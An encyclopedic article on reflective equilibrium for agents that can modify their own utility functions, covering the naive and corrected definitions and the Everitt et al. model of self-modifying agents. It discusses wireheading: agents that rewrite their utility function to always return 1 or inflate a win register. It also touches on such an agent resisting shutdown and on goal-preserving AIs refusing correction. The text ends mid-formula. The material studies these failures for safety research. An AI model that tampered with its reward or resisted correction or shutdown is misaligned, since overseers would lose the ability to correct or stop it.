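# Reflective equilibrium in decision theory: when an agent cannot gain by changing its own utility function

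## Utility functions, self-modification and the idea of reflective equilibrium

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, based on what it believes and prefers. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person or a computer program. Most of the theory takes the agent's preferences and way of choosing as given. Some agents, though, can also choose whether to change themselves. A program may be able to rewrite its own code, and a person can train or break a habit. Here, an agent is in reflective equilibrium when no available change to its utility function, reasoning or decision procedure looks better to it than staying as it is.

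Reflective equilibrium is easy to describe in words but harder to define formally, because under the obvious formula every agent would add a constant to its own utility function. To see why that result is absurd, readers need some understanding of what the numbers in a utility function mean.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure which outcome an act will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability given the act, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), and the standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

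The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without one has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home gives a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

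The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's preferences between gambles. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey four axioms has a utility function, in the sense that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness) and must not prefer them in a circle (transitivity). If it ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to it as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same third option, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison must not change which side the agent prefers (independence).

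The proof constructs the function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then finding, for each outcome in between, the gamble between those two that the agent likes exactly as much. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the middle outcome's utility. The walker likes carrying an umbrella in the dry exactly as much as a fair coin toss between getting wet and walking dry without one, so carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.5. The function describes the walker's desire to stay dry, and the theorem doesn't require the walker to have a number in mind or to want a high one.

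The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, so preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, which means we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. If we add 100 to each of the walker's utilities, the expected utility of every act rises by 100, because the probabilities of an act's outcomes sum to 1. Taking the umbrella is still better by one point. Other changes to the utilities can change which act is best, as the encyclopedia's second set shows.

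| Utility function | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Original plus 100 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 105 | 104 |
| Respaced | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

The respaced function ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the original but reverses the choice. The utility of carrying the umbrella was halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes. It is now only a third of the way up, which is too low to beat a 40% chance of the best outcome. The relative spacing of the utilities therefore reflects the agent's preferences, but their absolute level does not. Utilities of 100, 105 and 110 describe the same walker as utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the higher numbers don't mean the walker is better off.

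Utilities from two different functions cannot be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about people: a utility of 10 for Alice cannot be equated with a utility of 10 for Bob, because each number represents only that person's preferences. The same must be true of an agent and the agent it might become, if their utility functions differ.

### What an agent can change about itself

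Three things produced the walker's decision: the utilities, the belief that rain had a 60% chance (and the reasoning behind it), and the decision procedure, which is the rule that turned beliefs and utilities into a choice. Each could change without the others changing. The walker might stop minding rain, interpret clouds differently, or choose by another rule.

The decision procedure is the least familiar of these, because the main candidates recommend the same act in everyday choices. They differ over how to read "the probability of an outcome given the act". Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so an act can count as evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theory leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged and evaluates an act by what it would bring about in each state. Carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so both theories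 give the walker the same advice. They can recommend different acts when the act is correlated with a state it does not cause, as when somebody has already predicted the act, so two agents with the same utilities and beliefs can choose differently.

Not every change in an agent is a self-modification. A walker who hears the forecast and raises her estimate of the chance of rain from 60% to 80% has learned something using the same reasoning as before. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this distinction in a mathematical model of self-modifying agents, which treats the agent's policy, utility function and prediction model as separate components. In that model, revising the prediction model is part of how the agent works, not an action it chooses for the sake of utility. Self-modification is an action the agent chooses by weighing its expected consequences, as it would when deciding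 whether to take an umbrella. The model also has the agent modify itself only for a strict gain, sensibly, because a change with no improvement is wasted effort. Reflective equilibrium needs the same convention, since otherwise an agent that could replace itself with an exact equal would count as unsettled.

For a computer program, the clearest case of self-modification is changing its own source code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) identifies two limits to what a theory of such changes covers. First, an agent that does not know it can modify itself may do so by accident, with poor results, and its preferences about the change then have no effect. Second, an agent that keeps its utility function may still interfere with the percepts that the function takes as input, so proving that it will keep the function does not rule out such interference.

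Building a new agent belongs under the same heading. The Alignment Forum's entry *reflective stability* treats constructing a successor and modifying one's own code as a single choice, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the walker has to leave the packing to an assistant. An assistant who chooses by the original utilities will pack the umbrella, and one who chooses by the respaced utilities will leave it behind. By the walker's own numbers the first assistant is worth 5 and the second is worth 4. Now drop the assistant, and suppose instead that the walker could wake up tomorrow with the respaced utilities. The umbrella stays at home again, and the walker tonight should again expect 4. Whether the one who packs is a changed self or somebody else makes no difference to who gets wet. (An agent might care about the difference for its own sake, but then that concern belongs in its utility function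 with everything else.)

An agent can be stable in one part and not in another. The Alignment Forum entry calls an agent stable "in some regard" if it would only build successors that think as it does in that regard. A program that values nothing but paperclips is stable in its utility function, since it would only try to build other programs that value paperclips, but it might still replace its decision procedure. A stable part can also be flawed. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* observes that at least two quite different decision procedures seem to recommend their own use, so designers who dislike the one their system has cannot count on the system to correct it.

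A further difficulty is that an agent can also change the machinery it uses to judge changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, called this an unsolved problem in *Re: Changing the value system of FAI* (2006), a message to a mailing list on artificial intelligence. He wanted a rigorous account of how an expected utility maximiser would rewrite its own source code, including the code that does the rewriting, and found that classical decision theory ran into an infinite recursion. The message also explains why the three parts are worth keeping separate. Yudkowsky set aside agents whose utility function depends on facts they have yet to discover, as human goals seem to, because the recursion was hard enough with a constant utility function.

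### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of reflective equilibrium began in the theory of justification rather than decision theory, when Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 what justifies the rules of logic. According to the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman held that an inference is justified if it conforms to valid rules, and that rules are valid if they agree with the inferences people accept. He acknowledged that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. People amend a rule when it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. The resulting agreement is the only justification the rules or the inferences need.

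John Rawls named the method in 1971 and extended it to morals. A person starts with considered judgments, which are those made calmly, with adequate information and with nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that account for these judgments and, where the two conflict, revise whichever seems less credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which fits principles to the initial judgments with minor corrections, from the wide version that Rawls favoured. The wide version considers all plausible rival principles and the arguments for them, a standard Rawls doubted anyone could meet.

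All this concerns coherence among a person's beliefs. The difference from the decision-theoretic sense is clearest in the formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021). The model's agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and scores each combination of the two by a weighted sum. The score rises when the theory accounts for the commitments, when a few principles imply a great deal, and when the commitments stay close to the agent's initial ones. The agent picks the best theory for its commitments, then the best commitments for its theory, and repeats this until neither step changes anything. The process has to stop because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls. But the scoring rule and its weights stay fixed throughout. A self-modifying agent may be able to change these too, and the proof that the process stops does not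 cover that case.

The wide version comes closer. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person who reaches it has no conflicts among their beliefs and can be confident that no alternative would seem more compelling on reflection. The article calls this a kind of reflective stability. Replacing "compelling" with "preferable" gives nearly the definition this section began with. But the substitution matters, because someone may be fully convinced of a painful truth, with every other belief in line with it, and still take a pill to forget it if forgetting would make life go better. That person has coherent beliefs but is not in equilibrium in the decision-theoretic sense. The philosophical method also allows for conversion, in which a person finds a new outlook convincing even though it contradicts what they believed before. An agent that judges every change by its current utility function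 could not adopt new values in this way.

Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, makes a proposal in moral philosophy that falls between the two. It keeps Rawls's demand that a moral theory answer to our intuitions but adds a second way of meeting it. The theory may either entail the intuition or approve of our having it. For example, utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on well-being, implies that punishing an innocent person could be right in some circumstances. This counts against utilitarianism on Rawls's test, but it need not on Eggleston's if utilitarianism also implies that it is good for people to have the intuition that such punishment is wrong, for instance because those who have it do less harm. Eggleston's test therefore judges a state of mind by the consequences of being in it, as a self-modifying agent does when it assesses itself. However, the test is meant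 to help us decide which moral theory to affirm, not to choose a new set of intuitions.

It is unclear who first gave the phrase its decision-theoretic meaning, and the idea seems to be older than the label. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes basing the goals of a powerful AI on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The essay already contains most of the idea, which it calls consistency "under reflection". According to Yudkowsky, humans lack this consistency because everyone has parts they would change if they could. For example, a man called Fred has decided to kill somebody out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the earlier one. The essay also considers what happens if an AI's programmers do not get it right on the first try. An expected utility maximiser that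 can modify itself but has a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function, so Yudkowsky looked for a way to make the function correctable that would itself stay stable when the AI modified itself.

The phrase appears by December 2008 in Yudkowsky's blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, where it still refers to people. The AI is to work from the possible "reflective equilibria of the whole human species". The post also says, without using the phrase, that if an AI improves itself haphazardly, its values may drift until it is clever enough to guarantee its own improvements, at which point the values freeze.

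Later writers combine the two uses. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* ends the moral philosopher's procedure when you no longer have any urge to change your moral outlook or your rules for revising it, so the stopping point depends on whether you want to change yourself. It warns that errors in the starting point are likely to produce false convergence. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the site If Anyone Builds It, applies the idea to AIs. It argues that AIs that modify themselves for long enough will probably settle into a reflective equilibrium in which their core preferences barely change, and will then have no reason to think their goals defective, however people feel about them. Critics of Rawls's method similarly complained that a person with strange enough convictions, held tenaciously enough, could reach equilibrium on almost any moral view.

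## An agent that adds a constant to its utility function

Suppose a machine cares only about making paperclips. Its utility function, U, is the number of paperclips it makes, and it expects to make 10. The machine can replace U with another function, U'. It is in reflective equilibrium if no replacement looks better to it than keeping U. To write this as a formula, we need a number for how good each replacement looks to the machine.

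Expected utility seems the natural choice, since the machine already uses it to compare acts. The naive definition therefore gives each function the expected utility that the machine would have if it adopted that function. An agent with utility function U is in equilibrium if, for every available U',

E[U' | switch to U'] ≤ E[U | keep U].

The left side scores the results of switching by U', and the right side scores the results of staying the same by U.

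People do reason in this way. *Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, a question on the forum LessWrong, offers two accounts of rationality for an agent that can change its own preferences. On the first, the agent should avoid any change that scores badly under its current function. On the second, the naive definition, a change is rational if the new function yields a higher expected utility. The questioner finds intuitions that support each account. We don't expect Gandhi to take a pill that would make him want to murder people, but we often think that unhappy people should change their goals to be happier.

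### Two ways to score higher

Suppose the machine adopts U + 100, which assigns 100 to making no paperclips, 101 to making one, and so on. This is a positive affine transformation of U, so the machine keeps the same preferences, acts the same way and still expects to make 10 paperclips. But every outcome now scores 100 more, so the left side of the inequality is 110, while the right side is 10. The machine was therefore not in equilibrium.

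The agent is still not in equilibrium after the switch, because it could now move to U + 200 and expect 210. For any constant c above zero, E[U + c | switch to U + c] = E[U | keep U] + c. By the naive definition, no agent that can add constants to its utility function is ever in equilibrium, whatever it values. It also has no best change to make, because there is no largest c. The convention that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain doesn't rule out these changes, because all of the gains are strict.

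Adding a constant does no damage, but replacing the whole utility function with a constant can. Let K be a function that always returns 1,000. The machine's expected utility under K is 1,000, so the naive definition favours the switch by 990 points. But a machine with K has no reason to prefer any act to any other, so it might keep making paperclips or it might stop. Suppose it would make 2 on average. A machine that cared only about paperclips would then have cut its expected output from 10 to 2 by switching. The naive definition would also favour switching to a function that always returned 11.

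Worse, the verdict on K depends on how we write down the machine's preferences. Written as U, they give an expected utility of 10, and K wins. Adding 1,000 to U raises the expected utility to 1,010, so K loses, even though the constant doesn't change the machine's preferences or anything it would choose.

### Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1

An obvious fix is to put all the functions on a common scale before comparing them, for example by giving the worst possible outcome 0 and the best 1, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. Suppose the machine can make anything from 0 to 20 paperclips and expects to make 10. Rescaled, U is the number of paperclips divided by 20, so the machine's expected utility is 0.5. U + 100 runs from 100 to 120 and rescales to the same function. So does every positive affine transformation of U, so the machine can't gain by adding a constant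 to U or multiplying it by a positive one.

The patch also excludes K, but only because K's best and worst outcomes have the same utility, so rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. A function can be easy to satisfy without being constant, such as one that returns 1 if the sun rises tomorrow and 0 otherwise. This function already runs from 0 to 1, and the machine's expected utility under it is almost 1, about twice what it gets from U. Under the patched definition, the machine should therefore switch from valuing paperclips to valuing the sunrise, which it cannot affect. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* restricts every utility function to the range from 0 to 1 from the start, yet its "hedonistic" agents, which judge by their future utility function, still do best by adopting one that is always satisfied.

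Rescaling also makes the score depend on outcomes the machine will never produce. If the best possible outcome were a million paperclips instead of 20, an expected 10 would score 0.00001, although the machine would make as many as before. The patch thus favours functions whose best outcome the machine can come close to achieving. If there is no limit to the number of paperclips, U has no best outcome to set at 1, so the patch does not apply to it.

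### Scoring every change by the current function

The left side of the naive inequality is in units of U' and the right side is in units of U, and, as with Alice and Bob, the two share no scale. Preferring K's 1,000 to U's 10 is like concluding that a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is warmer than one at 20 degrees Celsius. The mistake is worse with utilities, because they have no conversion formula like the one for temperatures.

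The corrected definition uses a single unit throughout. An agent with utility function U is in equilibrium if, for every available U',

E[U | switch to U'] ≤ E[U | keep U].

U' now appears only to the right of the bar. Switching to U' changes what the machine will do, and so how many paperclips there will be, but the machine scores the result by the number of paperclips either way. The table compares the scores, assuming that a machine that valued only the sunrise would also make 2 paperclips.

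| Option | Naive score | Naive score after rescaling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep U | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Switch to U + 100 | 110 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Switch to K (always 1,000) | 1,000 | undefined | 2 |
| Switch to "1 if the sun rises" | almost 1 | almost 1 | 2 |

Under the corrected definition, the machine cannot gain from any of these changes. This result also no longer depends on how we write down the machine's preferences. If we use U + 1,000 instead of U, keeping that function scores 1,010 and switching to K scores 1,002, so the difference is still eight paperclips.

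In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk on how self-improving AI systems would behave, Omohundro (2009) gives the same reason for expecting them to protect their utility functions: the best way for a system to maximise its current utility function is to keep pursuing it rather than a different one. His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to burn them. The agent would then work against its original goal rather than just neglect it.

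To apply the corrected definition, the agent has to predict what its successor will do but score the result with its own current utility function. A small game illustrates the difference. It comes from a comment on a post by Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. An agent sends A or B, and later sends A or B again, knowing that a program may rewrite its utility function between the two moves.

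| Moves | Original function | Rewritten function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | -1 |
| A, then B | -1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Without the rewrite, the agent sends A twice and gets 10. With the rewrite, if it opens with A, its successor will follow with B, leaving it with -1 by the original function. It does better to open with B, since the successor will then send B too, for a score of 1. If the agent can decide whether the program runs, it compares 1 with 10 under the corrected definition and refuses. Under the naive definition it is indifferent, because an agent with the rewritten function could also expect 10.

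*Universal agents and utility functions*, a post by Heinisch, compares several models of an agent whose utility function can change. One model evaluates everything by the function it will have at the end. It will definitely accept an offer of maximal utility forever on the condition that it always takes the same default action from then on. Heinisch tentatively preferred a model that adds up the utility it experiences at each step, measured by the function it has at that step. But a commenter pointed out that such an agent would also try to acquire utility functions that give large values and are easy to satisfy. Another commenter then proposed an agent that rejects the offer because it judges the future by its current function, even when it knows it will later act on a different one.

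### When an agent should change its utility function

The corrected definition rules out most changes, though not all. One answer to the LessWrong question illustrates why: if a paperclip maximiser starts to value staples as well, the staples will compete with the paperclips for time, attention and steel, so there will be fewer paperclips. More generally, suppose an agent already picks the act with the highest expected U, and a new function would matter only by changing which act it picks. Then no new function can lead to a higher expected U, because the agent could already have picked whatever act the new function would lead it to. Such an agent is in equilibrium without being attached to its utility function.

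Exceptions arise when one of those two conditions fails. A new function might affect outcomes other than through the agent's acts, because a machine's utility function is physically stored and takes up space. Omohundro notes that if storing the function used enough resources, the system might delete the parts it did not expect to use. If our machine could make an eleventh paperclip by freeing memory this way, switching would score 11 instead of 10, and the machine would not be in equilibrium until it switched.

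The other condition fails for people, who often don't do what they judge to be best. The answer about staples describes someone who wants to be a diplomat but finds papers on foreign policy extremely boring. This person might do well to cultivate an interest in such papers for their own sake. Similarly, a child who enjoys reading will probably read more than one who gets $5 per book finished. The answer calls this a bit risky, because the new interest could compete with the old goal if circumstances change. The would-be diplomat should also weigh that risk, judging it by how it affects the old goal.

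Current values can explain both of the questioner's examples. Gandhi refuses the pill because the murders would be terrible by the values he has now. An unhappy person who gives up a hopeless ambition may also be judging by current values, if happiness is among them. How much ambition the person should give up for a given gain in happiness depends on how much they value each now. Giving up the ambition would be bad advice only for someone who cared about it and not at all about being happy.

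### Why the inequality is weak

The corrected definition has to use ≤ rather than < because U and U + 100 tie at 10. With a strict inequality, keeping U would have to score higher than every alternative, which is impossible when an alternative leads to the same behaviour. Any agent that could add a constant to its utility function would then be out of equilibrium, as under the naive definition.

If the machine is in equilibrium with U, it is therefore also in equilibrium with any equivalent function aU + b, where a is greater than zero, such as 2U or U + 100. This assumes that the same changes are open to it and that none of these functions has side effects, such as needing more storage. Under the strict-gain convention, the machine keeps its current function. Without the convention, it might switch from U to U + 100 and back, with no effect on the paperclips. *Self-Modification of Policy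 and Utility Function in Rational Agents* lets its agents break ties however they like. Those that judge by their current function still make only harmless changes, provided that they also foresee how a modification will affect their later actions.

Two functions that aren't equivalent can also tie, depending on what the machine believes. Suppose U counts both steel and gold paperclips, but U' counts only steel ones. A machine that is certain it will never find gold expects 10 paperclips with either function, so it has no objection to switching to U', even though it would be giving up a preference. If it thought there was even a small chance that it would find gold and have to choose between gold and steel, it would keep U.

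### Changes to reasoning and decision procedure

Beliefs and decision procedures can change as well as utilities. Let an agent A consist of a utility function U, its beliefs P (including the reasoning that produces them) and a decision procedure D. Write Value_A(x) for the value that A assigns to an option x when it applies D to its current beliefs and utilities. Then A is in reflective equilibrium if, for every available agent A' = (U', P', D'),

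Value_A(become A') ≤ Value_A(remain A).

If U' is the only difference, this reduces to the corrected definition. "Value" replaces "E" because decision procedures can disagree about how to calculate expected utility, so a causal and an evidential decision theorist may value the same change differently.

An agent can make a version of the naive mistake here too. Suppose somebody offers the machine a forecasting module that predicts a million paperclips whatever the machine does. Installing it is worth a million paperclips according to the new module's forecasts, but less than 10 according to the machine's current ones, because a machine that expects a million paperclips regardless of what it does has no reason to look after its steel. Likewise, someone could write a decision procedure that gives the highest possible score to whatever it chooses. An agent that judged each procedure by that procedure's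 own scores would adopt this one.

Real improvements can still pass the test. A machine that knows it has often been wrong about steel deliveries may calculate that a better prediction module would raise its output to 12. It only needs to know that the new module's predictions will tend to be more accurate, not what they will be.

The agent can judge only with its current beliefs and procedure, which may be faulty. If the machine wrongly believes that the better module is broken, it will reject it and still count as being in equilibrium. We can get a counterpart of stability "in some regard", as *reflective stability* defines it, by restricting A' to agents that differ from A in a single part.

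### "Utilons" and the function in memory

In a long forum discussion, one commenter defended the naive definition. The commenter accepted that replacing an agent's current function, F0, with another function, F1, would score low under F0, but thought it would probably score high under F1. An agent that fully understood its own workings could therefore compare the possible functions and pick whichever yielded the most "utilons", an informal name for units of utility. The commenter thought humans don't do this partly because they can't inspect or rewrite themselves well enough, and partly because they have a further goal of never changing their goals, which an AI might not have.

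The reply was that the agent's utility function doesn't need a clause about preserving itself. The agent is trying to maximise F0, not to get utilons, and F0 won't be maximised if the agent turns itself into something that maximises F1. In a numerical example from the same discussion, a paperclip maximiser considers switching to a function that values stored energy. It predicts that if it switches, it will have 10^30 paperclips and 10^30 megajoules of energy by the time it has used up the galaxy. If it doesn't switch, it will have 10^32 paperclips. Its current function returns the number of paperclips, so not switching scores a hundred times higher.

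The defender of utilons then looked for a common scale, and asked whether a researcher watching two AIs, one that cares about paperclips and another that cares about things like jellyfish and black holes, could tell which was happier on average. The reply was that the researcher might be able to if the AIs had anything like happiness, but they wouldn't necessarily care about it. This objection to the naive definition is more fundamental than the one about units. Even if somebody found a way to compare satisfaction across utility functions, so that K's 1,000 stood for more satisfaction than U's 10, a machine that cares only about paperclips would have no reason to want the satisfaction. According to the same reply, if an agent may swap its function for an easier one, it might as well decide that maximising anything is hard work and switch to caring about nothing.

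In *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a short LessWrong entry, Vladimir_Nesov and Zack_M_Davis defend the title's slogan on similar grounds. Decision theory is meant to help you win, but it does not specify what counts as winning. It can correct mistakes about what you want and inconsistencies among your wants, but otherwise it takes them as given. The naive definition breaks this rule because it ranks what agents want by how easy it is to get.

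*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes a more careful objection to the idea that rational agents keep their goals. It argues that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means required by any goal it still has, because the agent no longer needs the means to the abandoned goal. The article distinguishes rationality about means from rationality about ends, and maintains that people who expect AIs to preserve their goals rely only on the first, which does not forbid dropping a goal.

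The corrected definition can withstand this objection because it doesn't imply that any change is irrational. It compares two options using U, the utility function the agent has when it chooses. An expected utility maximiser with U expects 2 paperclips if it switches to K and 10 if it doesn't, so it will reject the switch as it would any other option that loses eight paperclips. The objection is stronger against predictions about agents that follow only the weaker rule of taking the necessary means to whatever goals they have at the time. That rule doesn't obviously stop an agent from moving from one goal to another.

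Suppose someone builds an agent that really does want utilons, a machine that aims to maximize the output of whatever function its memory contains. Its memory currently contains U. The corrected definition can be applied with that output, M, as the machine's utility function. The machine's expected M is 10 if it leaves its memory alone, 110 if it writes in U + 100, and 1,000 if it writes in K. Every result that made the naive definition absurd accurately describes this machine.

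But then the machine's utility function is M, not U. The function in its memory is part of the world that it acts on, like the steel. Omohundro gives the similar example of a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is to make the number in the register as big as possible, the robot can skip the chess and simply increase the number, but if its utility function concerns the games themselves, it gains nothing by doing this. He also mentions an agent that values the total time for which the utility function inside it has the value zero, and so does best by overwriting that function.

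The two aims can be hard to tell apart in a program, because a programmer could write the same code with either in mind. A poster on the same forum imagined code that sets a variable called Utility to the number of paperclips created, then repeatedly takes whichever action would maximise Utility. Whether this program would edit itself depends on how it predicts the effects of an action. If it predicts how many paperclips there will be, it has no reason to change the variable directly, but if it predicts what number the variable will contain, doing so is the easiest way to succeed.

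Another answer to the LessWrong question proposes that if you want to change a utility function, it's not your actual one. This is true of the machine that pursues M, which wants to overwrite U because U is not what it pursues. But the rule is too strong in general, because the would-be diplomat wants to change an actual utility function for reasons that come from that function. The same answer raises the problem of a regress, in which an agent has a second function for judging its first, a third for judging its second, and so on. The corrected definition avoids the regress by taking U to be whichever function the agent in fact uses to compare its options, including the option of changing itself.

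The machine that pursues M has no reason to give up M itself, since a successor that didn't care about the output would probably leave it lower than it could be. Whether the machine reaches equilibrium depends on its memory. If the memory can hold only numbers up to some maximum, the machine will write in a function that always returns the maximum, and will then gain nothing by rewriting it. If there were no maximum, every function it could write would be worse than some other, so the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility would not select any act.

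## A chess agent that can make its utility function always return 1

The paperclip machine decided only once whether to change its utility function. An agent that acts many times may be able to change itself at every step, so its successors must also refuse bad changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, analyzes this case mathematically, with a chess player as its example.

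The agent plays chess by submitting strings such as "Knight F3" to a text interface, which returns the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's utility function is the latest reward. Its designer expects it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

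### Actions that choose the next utility function

At each time step in the model, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a percept, which for the chess player is the state of the game and the reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the agent's beliefs give the probability of each percept after each action.

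Every action is a pair (m, U'), where m affects the world, as a chess move does, and U' is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent with utility function U leaves itself unchanged by choosing U' = U. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power over itself by letting it adopt any function in the available set at any step. If an agent turns down harmful changes even then, it should also turn them down when it has fewer opportunities to change itself.

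Each utility function gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying the utility it will get k steps from now by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If every step scores 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. No function can yield a higher total, so the agent can't keep gaining by adding constants to its utility function, but the function that always returns 1 reaches this maximum.

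The model also assumes that utilities and beliefs are "modification-independent". Utility depends on the moves and percepts in the history but not on the record of self-modifications, and the probability of a percept doesn't depend on how the agent has modified itself. A designer therefore can't make the agent safe by giving it a utility function that punishes self-modification. According to the paper, such punishment is unnecessary, and it is undesirable because some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program faster without altering what it does. It may also be hard to write a utility function that permits only those changes.

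In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. It can't choose from all possible policies, because each policy specifies which policy to adopt next after every history, and for any set of policies, there are more rules of this kind than policies in the set. The model therefore assigns names to some policies, for instance by identifying them with computer programs, and the agent can choose any named policy.

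At least for an agent that can't modify itself, choosing a utility function is no more restrictive than choosing a policy, because every policy maximises some utility function. Given any policy π, we can define a utility function that returns 1 if the latest action is the one π would have chosen and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. For example, a chess player that always resigns at once maximises a utility function that rewards resigning at once. We therefore can't infer anything about how a successor will behave just from knowing that it will maximise some utility function.

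This result also gives the naive definition another absurd consequence. The chess player could adopt the function that rewards it for following its existing policy. It would then get a perfect score while making the same moves and losing the same games as before.

### Three ways to value the future

To value an action, the agent adds the utility of the current step to the discounted value of the steps after it. If the agent might change, the action's value also depends on whether the agent judges later steps by its current utility function or its future one, and whether it predicts its later actions from its current policy or its future one.

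| Agent | Utility function that judges later steps | Policy that it expects to choose later actions | Value of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | E[U'(h') + γ V(π, h')] |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | E[U(h') + γ V_U(π, h')] |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have then | E[U(h') + γ V_U(π', h')] |

Here h' is the history including the current step, π is the current policy and π' is the next one. V_U(π, h') is the value, measured by U, of all the steps after h' if the actions come from π. V without a subscript measures each later step by the utility function the agent will have at that step. The formula for the hedonistic agent uses π, but the results below are the same with π'.

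The hedonistic agent repeats the naive definition's mistake at every step, and the realistic agent applies the corrected definition. The ignorant agent judges by the right function but mispredicts its own future actions. An agent could understand its own circuits completely and still be ignorant in this sense if it didn't use that knowledge when valuing its actions. More typically, an agent is ignorant because its designer assumed that nothing in the world can affect the agent's workings. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as built on this assumption. AIXI treats its policy as fixed whatever happens in its environment, much as someone playing a video game doesn't expect the game to change them.

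For the ignorant and realistic agents, a new utility function matters only because it changes later behaviour, so changing the function is just one way of changing the policy. Only the hedonistic agent can gain from a new function that leaves its behaviour unchanged.

### Two games of chess

Suppose the agent plays two games, one at each step, and gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. With the constant function it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would win only 10%. It can submit the command during the first game without harming its play, and the change takes effect before the second. We can leave out discounting because there are only two steps.

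| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep U | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Switch to the constant function | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the function that always returns 1. It has no reason to try even in the first game, because it will judge that game by the new function too. If it doesn't try in either game, it can expect to win 0.2 games instead of 1.2. Even if it correctly predicted its poor play in the second game, it would still score the switch at 2, because the new function returns 1 for a loss.

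The ignorant agent is indifferent about submitting the command because, although it correctly judges the second game by U, it expects to play that game as well as ever. If submitting the command meant forfeiting the first game, the agent would refuse, because 0 + 0.6 is less than 1.2. But it would refuse only because of the forfeited game, and would still not foresee the damage to the second.

The realistic agent's scores are the numbers of games it would win, so it keeps U. During the second game, the agent is indifferent to which function it adopts next, because no games will follow.

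### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 of the paper generalises the hedonistic column. If the constant function is available, adopting it at every step is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, whatever else the agent does, because the agent then scores 1 at every step and reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The agent strictly gains unless it already expects a perfect score.

After the change, the agent might not mind being switched off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and could be hard to stop. The paper leaves open which to expect. The answer presumably depends on how the agent counts time after a shutdown, since a utility function that always returns 1 gives it a reason to survive only if being switched off stops the 1s.

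According to Theorem 15, if two policies differ only in which self-modification they make at one point, an ignorant agent values them equally. This assumes that the available policies, utilities and beliefs do not depend on past modifications. The agent may therefore make any modification, including one that ruins its performance. Physical damage can also be a self-modification. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy.

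Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Let U be its original utility function, and let its initial policy π_1 maximise the realistic value. Let π_t be the policy it has at step t, after any changes. If U and the agent's beliefs are modification-independent, then for every history h that the agent's own actions can lead to,

Q_U(h, π_t(h)) = Q_U(h, π_1(h)),

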